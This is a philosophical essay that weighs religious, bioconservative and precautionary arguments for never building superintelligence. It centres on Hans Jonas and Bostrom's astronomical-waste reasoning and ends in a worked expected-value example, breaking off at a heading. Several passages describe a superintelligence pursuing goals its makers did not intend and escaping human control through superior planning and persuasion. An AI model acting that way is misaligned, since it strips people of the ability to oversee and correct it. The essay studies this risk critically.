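# Bioconservative, religious and moral-humility arguments against building superintelligence

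## What it would mean to forgo superintelligence, and three kinds of reason for it

Several traditions hold that human beings should accept limits on their power to remake themselves and the world. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in the 1970s that modern technology gives people new duties towards future generations. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed that humanity give up whole lines of research that he considered too dangerous. Michael Sandel, Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, writing mainly about genetics and medicine, defended the human condition as people have known it. Religious writers have warned against pride for far longer. Most of these writers were concerned with genes, drugs or nuclear weapons, but people now use their arguments to debate whether anyone should ever build artificial superintelligence.

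Superintelligence is an artificial system that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of intellectual work. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The draft book chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* treats his description as canonical. Bostrom allowed for cultured brain tissue as well as computers, but in current debate the word nearly always means software. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that some experts use a higher threshold, the combined intelligence of humanity.

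Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence "is arriving", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, the forecaster Kokotajlo (2026) estimated a chance of about 50% that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028. Legislators in London and Washington have proposed bills to prohibit superintelligence.

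Those bills define superintelligence differently from Bostrom. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the American proposal, counts any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would cover a machine no more capable than a competent office worker. The British bill, as quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), defines superintelligence by its power to override or disable the authorities and so damage national security, rather than by its intellect. This makes superintelligence dangerous by definition. Bostrom's definition is more useful for weighing the reasons against building it, because some of those reasons have nothing to do with danger and his definition leaves open whether superintelligence is dangerous.

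To forgo superintelligence is to decide never to build it, whereas a pause ends once stated conditions are met. US Senator Bernie Sanders's bill includes both. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), it would permanently prohibit superintelligence and halt other advanced AI only until a new federal department has written safety rules. An open letter of October 2025 asked for a "prohibition", but Hunt's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* describes the proposed ban as lasting until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, which makes it a pause with demanding conditions. If those conditions are never met, the pause has the same practical effect as a permanent ban, though it still allows for a reason to start again.

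Slowing development is different from forgoing superintelligence. Anthropic's six-week delay to a training run, which The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported in November 2026, postpones superintelligence without ruling it out. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the moving cap that OpenAI's leaders want, with safeguards before each step up. That cap would also only delay superintelligence. Forgoing it would leave most AI in place. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, exempts AI for science, defence and commerce from the worldwide ban he campaigns for, and a society that gave up superintelligence could keep programs that read scans or predict protein structures.

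### What humanity would lose

All these traditions have to answer Bostrom's view. "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable future development. The second half of that definition requires no deaths. Bostrom listed permanent stagnation, along with extinction, as a form of existential catastrophe. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the most that anyone could feasibly achieve. "Curtailed potential" covers any future in which humanity survives but permanently falls far short of the good it could have achieved.

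By Bostrom's definition, a world that forgoes superintelligence seems to suffer a catastrophe of the same kind as extinction, even though its people could be healthy and at peace for a million years. This conclusion needs two further premises. The first is that technological maturity is out of reach without superintelligence, and the second is that a shortfall in technology brings a drastic shortfall in value. The traditions that defend human limits mostly dispute the second.

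An earlier, much-cited paper, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), estimates how large the shortfall might be. Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, holds about 10¹³ stars. He used existing estimates that advanced machinery could draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from the resources of a single star and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. Multiplying the number of stars by the operations per star, then dividing by the operations per brain, implies that the supercluster could sustain 10³⁸ simulated human lives at a time. Each century of delay in settling it therefore forfeits roughly 10³⁸ lives, or 10²⁹ every second. If only biological people count, at ten billion per star, the loss still exceeds ten trillion lives a second.

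Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should put safety before speed, even though numbers like these seem to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades, so whether the settlement happens at all matters far more than when. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since one per cent of a billion years is ten million. By the same ratio, a ten-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a hundred million.

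The argument thus counts strongly against forgoing superintelligence but hardly at all against pausing. Later usage has blurred this distinction. According to the EA Forum's entry on *astronomical waste*, writers typically use the phrase for the loss from failing to expand, whereas Bostrom was writing about the loss from delay. Forgoing superintelligence amounts to failure if expansion requires it, but neither of Bostrom's calculations shows that it does. A civilisation that spread between the stars with human crews and narrower AI might achieve much of his smaller figure, though nobody knows whether such a civilisation is possible.

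The argument also rests on the ethical premises that value adds up across persons, at least in large part, and that good in the distant future counts for nearly as much as good now. Bostrom stressed that one need not be a utilitarian to accept this, since the good that adds up could be friendship, character or beauty. But on a person-affecting view, which confines our obligations mainly to people who exist or will come to exist, lives that nobody ever lives do not count. Extinction would then take about 40 years from each of some six billion people (the population when he wrote), a disaster comparable in scale to world poverty and disease. On this view, forgoing superintelligence loses whatever it would have done for people alive today, some of whom would die waiting for it.

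### Whether superintelligence could deliver

For the living, the promised goods are cures, longer lives and abundance. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on "fixing the climate" and "massive prosperity", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil on the reversal of ageing and an end to hunger. The chapter argues against expecting these benefits. It argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine can have more of. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees each have abilities that suit their own lives, and a machine could far exceed people in some respects while lacking what a given problem requires. Hunger and climate change also persist partly because huge numbers of people, each following short-term interests, would have to act differently. There may be no solution that would work, arrive in time and be morally acceptable to everyone. The chapter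 concludes that enthusiasts mistakenly treat great intelligence as "virtual omnipotence", a phrase it borrows from the computer scientist Ernest Davis.

The chapter, whose latest citations date from 2024, also doubted that superintelligence was near, and that doubt is now much less convincing. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that frontier models now solve complex, multi-step problems on their own and write their own internal code. The chapter's point about coordination does not depend on how advanced AI is, but it applies to some goals more than others. A stable climate requires cooperation between governments that distrust each other, whereas a drug that halts a cancer requires a discovery, trials and a willing patient. Doubts about universal abundance are therefore better founded than doubts about medicine.

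Some experts expect neither great benefit nor great harm from AI. Those whom Amadori and colleagues group under the "replacement doctrine" think that AI will take over much human work without overturning the economic order or endangering the species. If they are right, forgoing superintelligence would sacrifice less than Bostrom's view implies and also prevent less harm. People who expect little benefit but fear great harm need a reason for the asymmetry. A decent one is that ending poverty requires the cooperation of billions of people, whereas an engineered disease could be released without anyone's cooperation. In either case, the loss is only the difference between what superintelligence would achieve and what people would achieve without it. Human researchers with narrower AI would find some of the same cures anyway, perhaps decades later, so those cures should not be counted as lost.

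### Three claims and the guaranteed case

Many of the people who would accept the loss are bioconservatives. Bioconservatism is the view that people should not use technology to change or surpass basic features of human nature, such as ageing or being born with traits nobody chose. Transhumanists, including Bostrom, hope that people will go beyond those features. Bioliberals don't recommend doing so, but would leave the choice to individuals and parents, within ordinary limits of safety and fairness. A superintelligent machine alters nobody's genes, so a bioconservative who objects to it needs a further argument, for instance that people living beside it would lose the striving or self-government that made them what they are.

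Objections to superintelligence, from bioconservatives or anyone else, rest on one or more of three claims.

The value claim is that a future without superintelligence is no worse than a good future with it. Someone might think, for example, that eighty years of work, friendship and children in a decently run country lack nothing that a machine could supply. If that is right, Bostrom's charge of curtailed potential fails, because there is no shortfall.

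The duty claim is that building superintelligence is wrong even if the resulting future would be better. For example, someone might hold that no generation may impose a ruler on all later ones, however wise and kind that ruler is.

The precautionary claim is that the danger is too great or too poorly understood. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the American bill, made this claim in a statement that the Los Angeles Times carried. He said that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be ...". He plainly thinks there is something to lose by not building it.

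Published arguments often mix the three kinds of reason. An author may describe dangers at length and then rest the conclusion on human dignity, so a reader cannot tell whether the conclusion depends on the dangers. To separate the three, suppose that superintelligence were certain to be safe and to deliver its promised benefits. A precautionary claim would then lapse, because danger was its only ground, and so would doubts about the benefits. But the woman content with her eighty years would still see no gain in superintelligence, and the opponent of permanent rulers would still think it wrong to build it.

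The guarantee must specify what happens without specifying whether it is good overall. It can stipulate that diseases end, lives lengthen and no machine harms anyone, but stipulating that people would be better off on the whole would make the value claim false by definition. Some worries are still hard to classify. In a November 2026 essay quoted by The Business Times, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman wrote that even with "perfectly aligned AI", which faithfully pursues the goals people intend for it, something far beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control". The guarantee fully answers this worry if control matters because an uncontrolled machine might do harm, but doesn't address it if people ought to govern themselves even where a machine would govern better.

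Such a guarantee will very likely never exist, but the test still works without one. Its purpose is to identify what an objection rests on, and it does not justify building anything.

The kind of reason also affects how long a ban should last. Dangers can shrink as people learn more, so a precautionary claim on its own supports only a pause. To support forgoing superintelligence permanently, it needs the extra premise that nobody could ever know the danger to be small enough. A duty claim can support a permanent ban directly, even if the ban would mean a great loss. Similarly, people who forbid experiments on unwilling patients can admit that such experiments might bring some cures sooner. Someone could accept every figure in *Astronomical Waste* and still hold that building superintelligence is wrong.

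But many philosophers who believe in duties let them give way when enough lives are at stake, and ten trillion lives a second would exceed any threshold drawn from ordinary cases. Bostrom wrote that views mixing utilitarian and other elements might or might not lead to his conclusions, depending on the mixture. Anyone who makes the duty claim must therefore either treat the duty as absolute or explain why people who will never exist cannot outweigh it.

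## Hans Jonas on the duty to preserve human life

Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born Jewish philosopher, argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984) that the living have a duty to make sure that human beings continue to exist. He also denied that humanity is an early stage of something better. Jonas was thinking mainly of pollution, dwindling resources and genetic engineering, but both ideas bear on superintelligence. The duty might forbid building it, whatever its expected benefits. People might also lose less by doing without it if humanity is not a step towards something better.

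In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that all earlier ethics assumed that the human condition is fixed, that people can therefore readily work out what is good for them, and that their actions don't reach very far. He illustrated this outlook with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone*, in which man ploughs the earth and fishes the sea without damaging either. Rules such as "love thy neighbour" concern people who are alive at the same time and deal with each other. Nobody blamed well-meaning, careful people for the remote, unintended effects of their actions.

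Jonas thought that modern technology had made those assumptions false. The effects of what people do now extend over the whole planet and into the lives of later generations, and many are irreversible. They also accumulate, so each generation acts in conditions that its predecessors created and that past experience doesn't cover. One person driving to work does no noticeable harm, but a billion people driving for a century can change the climate for descendants who had no say in it. In his view, people can now do far more than they can foresee or judge, so he called for a new kind of humility, based on the extent of their power rather than on their weakness.

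### The new imperative

Jonas's imperative is to act so that the effects of one's action are compatible with the permanence of genuine human life. He also stated it negatively, as a duty not to destroy the future possibility of such life. The negative form shows that the demand is modest in one respect, since people need not make later generations happy, only leave them able to live as human beings. Jonas addressed the imperative to governments more than to individuals, because private choices rarely endanger the species.

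Jonas contrasted this duty with Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, under which people may act only on principles they could will as a law for everyone. Kant's test is one of consistency. Lying promises fail it because if everyone made them, nobody would believe a promise. Jonas pointed out that a generation could, selfishly but without contradiction, choose to live well and let humanity end with it. Kant also asked people to imagine everyone acting as they do, whereas Jonas was concerned with what a whole society's combined actions will actually cause.

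The duty is also much stronger than its wording suggests. Jonas held that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness. He allowed that an individual might have a right to commit suicide but denied that humanity could ever have one. He therefore couldn't base the duty on how good future lives would be, and looked for its basis in nature instead.

### From living things to a duty

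Jonas's argument begins with metabolism. Unlike a stone, a living thing must keep exchanging matter with its surroundings or die. Jonas concluded that even the simplest organism has a purpose, which is to stay alive. Chernilo (2017) explains in *Responsibility* that Jonas saw metabolism as the first form of freedom, which evolution then developed by degrees up to human thought.

Jonas claimed that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and that a world containing beings for whom something matters is better than a world without any. In support, he remarked that anyone who tries to deny the worth of purpose has a purpose in doing so. But he ultimately called the claim an axiom, asking readers to accept it without proof.

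He then argued that humans, unlike a wolf hunting deer, can understand what their power does to other creatures and hold it back. For Jonas, anyone able to take responsibility already has it. If purposes are good and only humans can take responsibility for protecting them, the world would lose something irreplaceable if humans disappeared, so there ought to be humans. Jonas added that the duty to preserve humanity began only once humans existed, and that nobody could have had a duty to invent humanity before then.

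Jonas's model for such a duty is a newborn child. The baby has made no agreement and can offer nothing in return, yet Jonas wrote that its "mere breathing" places a duty on the people around it to take care of it. This is a good reply to the view that all duties come from agreements or mutual benefit. Future generations can't bargain with the living or repay them either.

But a newborn already exists, and neglect would wrong it, whereas if people stopped having children, no child would be neglected. The example therefore supports a duty to leave a habitable planet to whoever comes later more than a duty to ensure that there are future people. Jonas recognised this difference. He held that the duty to keep humanity in existence is owed to what he called the idea of Man, not to any future individual, so it depends on his theory of nature rather than on the example of the newborn.

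### Testing the argument

That theory has to derive duties from facts, and David Hume warned in the eighteenth century that no statement about what is implies, on its own, what ought to be. An organism's struggle to survive may show that survival matters to it, but not that its survival should matter to anyone else. The bacteria that cause tuberculosis sustain themselves as persistently as their host does, and hardly anyone thinks it wrong to kill them. Jonas could say that their purposes count for something and the patient's for more, but he would then need a way to rank purposes, and metabolism doesn't provide one.

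Bertrand (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, argues instead that Jonas's argument is about value from the beginning, so it never slips from fact to value but comes close to assuming what it should prove. Bertrand adds that Jonas needed a rational metaphysics, an account of the basic nature of reality that doesn't rely on religion, but never showed that one was possible. Jonas had a similar worry in 1972, when he wondered whether any ethics could restrain humanity's extreme powers without restoring a sense of the sacred, and admitted that he was stuck.

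I doubt a failed proof matters much to people who already think human extinction would be terrible, which is nearly everyone. It matters more in an argument with someone who thinks machines could replace humanity without loss, because that person rejects what the proof was meant to establish.

The word "genuine" is also unclear. Jonas deliberately avoided prescribing one picture of human life because he wanted to keep open what people might become. But he also required future people to be worthy of the human name, so the name must set some standard they could fail to meet. If it covers every member of the species, a permanently sedated population would qualify, and if it means any being capable of responsibility, a machine might too. Chernilo takes Jonas to be protecting people's ability to make their own laws, which puts Jonas closer to Kant than he liked to admit. Jonas certainly counted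 medieval serfs as fully human, though they made few of the laws they lived under, so he must have meant the capacity for self-government, whether or not people get to use it.

### Jonas's case against Bloch

Jonas chose his German title, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung*, as a reply to *Das Prinzip Hoffnung* ("The Principle of Hope"), the major work of the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch. Bloch thought that reality is unfinished and that things, including people, have not yet become what they have the potential to be. He summed this up in the formula "S is not yet P", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Bloch*. In a passage quoted in the encyclopedia's *Notes to Ernst Bloch*, he wrote that everybody lives mainly in the future and that a genuine present "is almost never there at all". His utopia was a society in which human beings would finally become what they had always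 been on the way to becoming.

Jonas first asked whether Bloch's utopia is possible. It needs abundance for everyone, and Jonas thought that food, raw materials and energy would run short. Even unlimited fusion power would eventually heat the planet. Superintelligence might find better crops and materials, which weakens this part of his case, but waste heat would still limit how much energy people can use on Earth.

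He then asked whether anyone should want it. Marx had held that true freedom begins where necessity no longer forces people to work, and Bloch hoped that hobbies would become people's vocations. Jonas replied that work loses its seriousness when nothing depends on it. A man who fishes when nobody needs the catch is only passing the time, because his family will eat even if he fails. If a whole society lived like this, the authorities would have to supply and supervise the hobbies, which would then no longer be spontaneous. Jonas believed that freedom consists in dealing with necessity and disappears along with it. This objection applies even more directly to a world in which machines do all the necessary work than to the socialism of the 1970s.

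Jonas disagreed most deeply with Bloch's idea that the authentic human being does "not yet" exist. He insisted that authentic human beings have been here all along, capable of greatness and wretchedness, happiness and torment, innocence and guilt. This ambiguity is part of being human, and nobody could remove it without removing freedom too. Socrates was already fully human, and so was an illiterate farmer of his time. People who think otherwise can easily come to treat the living as material for the future. Jonas wanted to pursue justice and charity for their own sake, without what he called "the bait of utopia".

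Suarez Muller argues that Jonas was wrong to separate responsibility from utopianism, and defends a "real utopianism" that includes responsibility. This is a fair objection to Jonas's wider attack on utopianism, since people can work towards a far better society without thinking less of those who live in this one. It does not refute Jonas's claim about the present, which concerns the worth of existing lives rather than the value of having plans.

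### Whether surpassing humanity would be a gain

Jonas's answer to Bloch is a claim about how good human life already is, so it would hold even if success were guaranteed. It also counts against Bostrom's charge of curtailed potential. If Jonas is right, people who never built superintelligence would be living complete human lives, rather than being stuck at an immature stage.

Jonas's critique of Bloch rules out the idea that people would become more truly human by being surpassed, or that their lives get their point from whatever comes after them. It doesn't rule out improvement, since something can be complete and still be made better. Jonas himself thought it better to feed the hungry and cure the sick, so his critique doesn't deny that a superintelligence that ended malaria would bring a gain.

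Jonas has more difficulty with whether minds greater than ours would themselves be a gain. He ranked living things by their freedom and awareness, with humans at the top. If that puts a dog above a bacterium, it should also put a being with far more freedom and awareness than a human above us. To deny this, he would have to say that responsibility is a threshold, so that a being either can answer for its actions or can't, and extra intelligence doesn't make it more answerable. I find this plausible for responsibility but not for everything else of value. A greater mind might understand more or make better music without being any more responsible.

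Jonas does have an answer to people who think humanity ought to create such minds. Nobody had a duty to invent humans, so it is hard to see why anyone would have a duty to invent their superiors. A single inhabited planet would also satisfy his imperative as fully as a galaxy of settlements, because the duty is to the idea of Man rather than to having as many people as possible. Jonas therefore rejects the adding up of lives on which *Astronomical Waste* relies, but he doesn't refute it. Someone who thinks that each additional good life makes the world better can agree with him about Socrates and still want ten trillion more people.

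### Three futures

Machines could replace humans peacefully and painlessly if people had fewer and fewer children and left the Earth to artificial minds that were content and well behaved. Jonas's imperative forbids even this, but his justification is less secure than the conclusion. In 1972 he explained the duty as one of preserving a foothold for morality in the physical world, through the existence of "mere candidates for a moral order". If machines could recognise duties and answer for what they did, they would seem to be candidates too.

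Jonas would probably reply that a machine has nothing at stake because it has no metabolism. But engineers could build a robot that has to find energy and replace its worn parts to keep running, and Jonas would then have to explain why a bacterium acts with a purpose and the robot only follows a routine. His case against replacing humans depends either on that explanation or on a special loyalty to the human species, for which his theory of nature gives no separate argument.

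In another future, humans live in comfort, free of illness and poverty, while machines decide everything. Jonas discussed a small version of this when he wrote about drugs that make schoolchildren want to learn and electrodes that calm aggression. He argued that people lose some of their dignity each time an impersonal mechanism replaces the human way of dealing with a human problem, even if they consented and there are no side effects. If a machine perfectly divided a river's water between two quarrelling villages, for example, the villagers would no longer argue, give way and live with the result. The objection therefore doesn't depend on danger, and it can support the claim that people have a duty to handle such matters themselves even when a machine would do it better.

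His politics make this harder to maintain. Jonas doubted that democracies could restrain themselves enough to protect the future, and Chernilo reports that he would accept rule by well-meaning technocrats as a lesser evil. A critic could object that if unelected experts may govern for the sake of survival, so may a machine that governs better. Jonas could answer that the experts are human, so someone still bears responsibility, and that their rule would last only as long as the emergency. The second answer seems better to me, because the imperative protects a possibility, and people under a temporary government can still resume governing themselves. After several generations of machine rule, perhaps nobody would remember how to run a court or a hospital, and the possibility would be gone even though no one had prohibited it.

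In the last future, a superintelligence helps people who can still direct it. It designs drugs and power stations, and the people choose which to use and can switch it off. Jonas's imperative does not forbid this, because humans still exist and answer for what they do, and later generations can choose differently.

Jonas would care whether people's control is real. *The Notion of Power in Hans Jonas' Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (Rosół, 2020) discusses a passage in which Jonas distinguishes three degrees of power. The first is power over nature. In the second, that power develops its own momentum and drives its supposed owners to keep using it, as when a company builds a more capable system because it expects its rivals to do so. The third is power over that power, which people need to regain control and which means being able to stop. A government that could switch off its superintelligence,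 but would lose a war or an election by doing so, would not really have this ability. Officials who approved plans they couldn't understand would be drifting towards the comfortable future in which machines decide. Jonas gives no test for telling when machines have gone from helping people to ruling them. If people really could keep control, though, his imperative would not require them to forgo superintelligence. His remaining objection would be that nobody may wager humanity's existence on keeping that control.

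### Jonas in recent work on AI

The duty of care that Jonas derived from the example of the newborn plays a small part in current debate about AI. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes this duty from liability for one's actions and from the obligation to justify them, and finds that the debate concentrates on liability and, to some extent, on justification. The focus on liability is understandable for most products, because courts can order compensation after an accident. Liability would be useless after human extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate.

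*La Última Frontera de La Filosofía* (2025) combines Jonas with the British philosopher Derek Parfit, taking from Jonas the obligation to secure humanity's future and from Parfit the tools for thinking about it rigorously. The two could disagree about superintelligence. The impersonal ethics that Parfit explored compares futures by how good they are, regardless of who lives in them, so it might favour happy machine successors, whereas Jonas would rule them out without comparing futures at all. Wojewoda (2025) draws on Jonas and Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology, to examine moral responsibility where intelligent machines are involved.

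Henriques (2025), in *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, uses Jonas to defend Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who in 2023 called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on training the most powerful systems. Yudkowsky expected that superhuman AI built under anything like current conditions would kill everyone on Earth, and thought that making it safe could take thirty years or more. Henriques invokes Jonas's advice to give the worse forecast more weight and concludes that people should hold back new technologies until they have enough data to dismiss the bad forecasts. This sets a condition for resuming development, so it supports a long pause rather than a decision to forgo superintelligence. Yudkowsky also accepted that people could in principle live alongside a much greater intelligence if they prepared properly.

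Terrones Rodríguez (2018), in *Inteligencia artificial y ética de la responsabilidad*, had already proposed Jonas's principle as a starting point for the ethics of AI in work, war, politics and human enhancement, and denied that this was technophobia. Like Henriques, he relied more on Jonas's caution than on the critique of Bloch. He opened with a passage in which Jonas contrasts evolution with technology's tendency to risk everything at once.

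## Precaution and giving the worse forecast more weight

People who accept Jonas's duty to keep humanity in existence can still disagree about superintelligence, because nobody knows whether it would end human life or greatly improve it. For decisions under such uncertainty, Jonas proposed a way to learn from frightening forecasts, which he called the heuristics of fear, and a rule about which gambles nobody may take.

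A heuristic is a method of finding things out, and Jonas's relies on his view that people often discover what they value only when they might lose it. Nobody would think of praising honesty, for instance, in a world without lies. *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1* (Gabriel, 2018) reprints a German passage in which Jonas says that people learn what they should preserve in human beings by foreseeing how technology might distort them. A woman who has never thought much about self-government might imagine her grandchildren letting a kindly machine make all their decisions. If the idea appals her, she has learned that self-government matters to her.

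This kind of fear takes effort, because the disasters have never happened and would mostly strike strangers. According to the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Jonas wanted forecasters to describe the remote effects of new technologies vividly and everyone else to learn to be moved by them. Telling people that they ought to feel an emotion is odd. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a strong normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, interprets Jonas as asking people to reflect imaginatively on what may happen to later generations.

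Jonas's method of vividly imagining feared outcomes doesn't by itself justify caution. Someone could just as vividly imagine a girl dying of leukaemia in 2090 because nobody built the machine that would have found a cure. Jonas therefore needed a further rule for choosing between a frightening forecast and a hopeful one.

### Bad forecasts and forbidden wagers

Jonas's rule is to listen more to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of salvation. He limited it to disasters that people have good grounds to think possible, not fearful fantasies. Within that limit, the bad forecast takes priority even if the evidence for the good one is equally strong. *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017) explains that this is advice about what to do, not what to believe. Similarly, most people who insure their houses against fire don't expect one.

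Jonas argued for giving the worse forecast more weight because the stakes are high and people predict poorly. He also thought that technologies gain momentum, so people are freest to stop at the beginning, when they know least. If they heed a warning and the disaster never comes, the warning may look foolish. Jonas considered it deeply unjust to mock alarmists for this, because they make their forecasts to prevent them from coming true. A society that gave up superintelligence might therefore never find out whether it had prevented a disaster or needlessly given up benefits such as a cure for cancer.

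Jonas set out his rule about gambles in a section of *The Imperative of Responsibility* on the element of wager in human action. He accepted that almost every action puts other people's interests at some risk, since nobody controls all the consequences, so forbidding all such risks would forbid acting at all. He allowed a leader to stake everything her people have if she does so for their sake and to avert a supreme evil, for example by fighting a war that her country may not survive against an invader who means to enslave it. But she may not take the same gamble to win a supreme good, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He also held that nobody may ever stake the "existence or essence of man as a whole".

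In a passage Gabriel includes, Jonas concluded that the exception for averting evil doesn't cover the great ventures of technology, because people undertake them to improve on what they already have and, at their most ambitious, to create a paradise on Earth. Abundance and much longer lives are benefits of this kind. An advocate of superintelligence who accepted Jonas's reasoning would have to argue that superintelligence is needed to avert an evil, perhaps an engineered plague that would kill everyone and that nothing else could stop.

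The word "essence" makes the rule much broader. Rendall notes that the rule's scope depends on what the essence of man is. If self-government is part of it, the rule would forbid superintelligence whenever there was a serious chance that machines would end up making all the decisions, even if nobody died.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle, a related idea in law and environmental regulation, concerns what to do about possible harms that science has not yet established. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, reports general agreement that Jonas laid the principle's theoretical foundation, although he never mentioned it. Bertrand thinks Jonas's idea and the principle are less closely related. He points out that Jonas wrote of *Vorsicht*, or caution, and never used the German legal term for the principle, *Vorsorgeprinzip*. Regulators also expect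 to revise precautionary measures as scientists learn more, whereas Jonas believed that the uncertainty would never go away.

The principle has weak and strong versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak one, under which governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A minister who accepts this version can't dismiss a ban on superintelligence merely because nobody has proved that superintelligence would be deadly, but she can still dismiss it because it would cost too much.

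In strong versions of the precautionary principle, uncertainty is itself a reason to act. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature says that activities likely to endanger nature should not proceed until people fully understand their possible harmful effects. A similar rule for AI would prohibit superintelligence until its developers could show that it was safe. Jonas's rule covers only threats to humanity as a whole, but it is stricter because no benefit can justify such a threat.

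*Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) reports the complaint that existing formulations of the principle are too vague to guide decisions. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner had tried to make the principle more precise in *A core precautionary principle* (2006).

### Gardiner's conditions

Gardiner began with the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to every decision, the rule would be absurd, because it would forbid crossing a busy road to buy an ice cream. Gardiner adapted conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and argued that the rule is reasonable when the people deciding have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options might lead to outcomes they could hardly accept. He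 added that the threats must be realistic.

Superintelligence largely meets the condition about probabilities. Nobody has built one, so there is no record from which to calculate the odds, and estimates depend heavily on personal judgement. Better evidence could change this. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues, however, that the precautionary principle is better justified by aversion to risk than by aversion to unknown probabilities. The choice of justification affects how long caution should last. Measuring the odds would give someone who dislikes unknown probabilities less reason to hold back, but someone who gives bad outcomes extra weight might still refuse a 10% chance of extinction.

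People could hardly accept human extinction, and it also seems realistic enough to count. A superintelligence might pursue goals its makers did not intend, and people might be unable to stop it because it would be better than them at planning, persuasion and engineering. This explanation is less well tested than the physics of greenhouse gases, and experts who expect AI only to take over human work would reject it. But it is far more specific than the idea that something could go wrong.

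The condition about gains is much harder to meet. On climate change, Gardiner could argue that people would give up relatively little by burning less coal and oil. But someone who believes that superintelligence would cure most diseases, or make Bostrom's trillions of future lives possible, cares a great deal about gains above the guaranteed minimum. The condition holds only for people who think a good human future already contains most of what matters. Gardiner's version of precaution therefore depends on something close to the value claim, although it doesn't require the two futures to be equally good.

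*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle captures what people find sensible in clear cases. It describes several precautionary practices in navigation and argues that they don't fall on any scale from weak to strong. For example, a captain in fog might slow down, post a lookout or stay in harbour, and each precaution deals with a different problem. Caution about AI could likewise mean making systems more capable in small steps, or isolating them from the internet, without giving up superintelligence altogether.

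### A worked example

Suppose that the value of humanity's future can be measured in points, with extinction scoring 0. Suppose also that building superintelligence has a 90% chance of producing a future worth 1,000 and a 10% chance of causing extinction, while forgoing it is certain to produce a future worth 50. The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. This is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900 for building and 50 for forgoing, so expected value strongly favours building. Maximin ranks options by their worst outcomes, so it favours forgoing (50) over building (0).

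Both results are disturbing. Expected value would favour building until the chance of extinction reached 95%, since even a 6% chance of 1,000 is worth 60. Maximin would favour forgoing even if the chance of extinction were one in a billion. A weighted average of the two measures would be a compromise, but with these figures the worst case would need more than about 94% of the weight for forgoing to score higher.

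Now suppose that a world without superintelligence has a 2% chance of extinction from other causes, such as an engineered virus or a nuclear war. The 10% chance of extinction in a world that builds it already includes all causes.

| Option | Value if humanity survives | Chance of extinction | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 1,000 | 10% | 900 | 0 |
| Forgoing, with no other dangers | 50 | 0% | 50 | 50 |
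| Forgoing, with other dangers | 50 | 2% | 49 | 0 |

Maximin no longer favors either choice, because the worst outcome of both is extinction. A small, realistic change has therefore removed the rule's whole case for forgoing superintelligence. The compromise doesn't support forgoing it either. Both worst cases have a value of 0, so building now wins unless the worst case gets all the weight.

The comparison also depends heavily on the figure of 50. If a good human future without superintelligence were worth 950, forgoing superintelligence would be the better choice on expected value alone, by 931 to 900, even with the 2% chance of extinction. Rendall gives a medical example with the same odds as building. A doctor can treat a patient's acne with a drug that will relieve it or one that has a 90% chance of clearing it up and a 10% chance of killing him. She should prescribe the safer drug,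 because clear skin is only slightly better than improved skin. If the patient had a fatal tumour, the riskier drug might be the right choice. Humanity's situation is closer to the acne case if human life is already complete, as Jonas believes, and closer to the tumour case on Bostrom's view.

### Sunstein's objection

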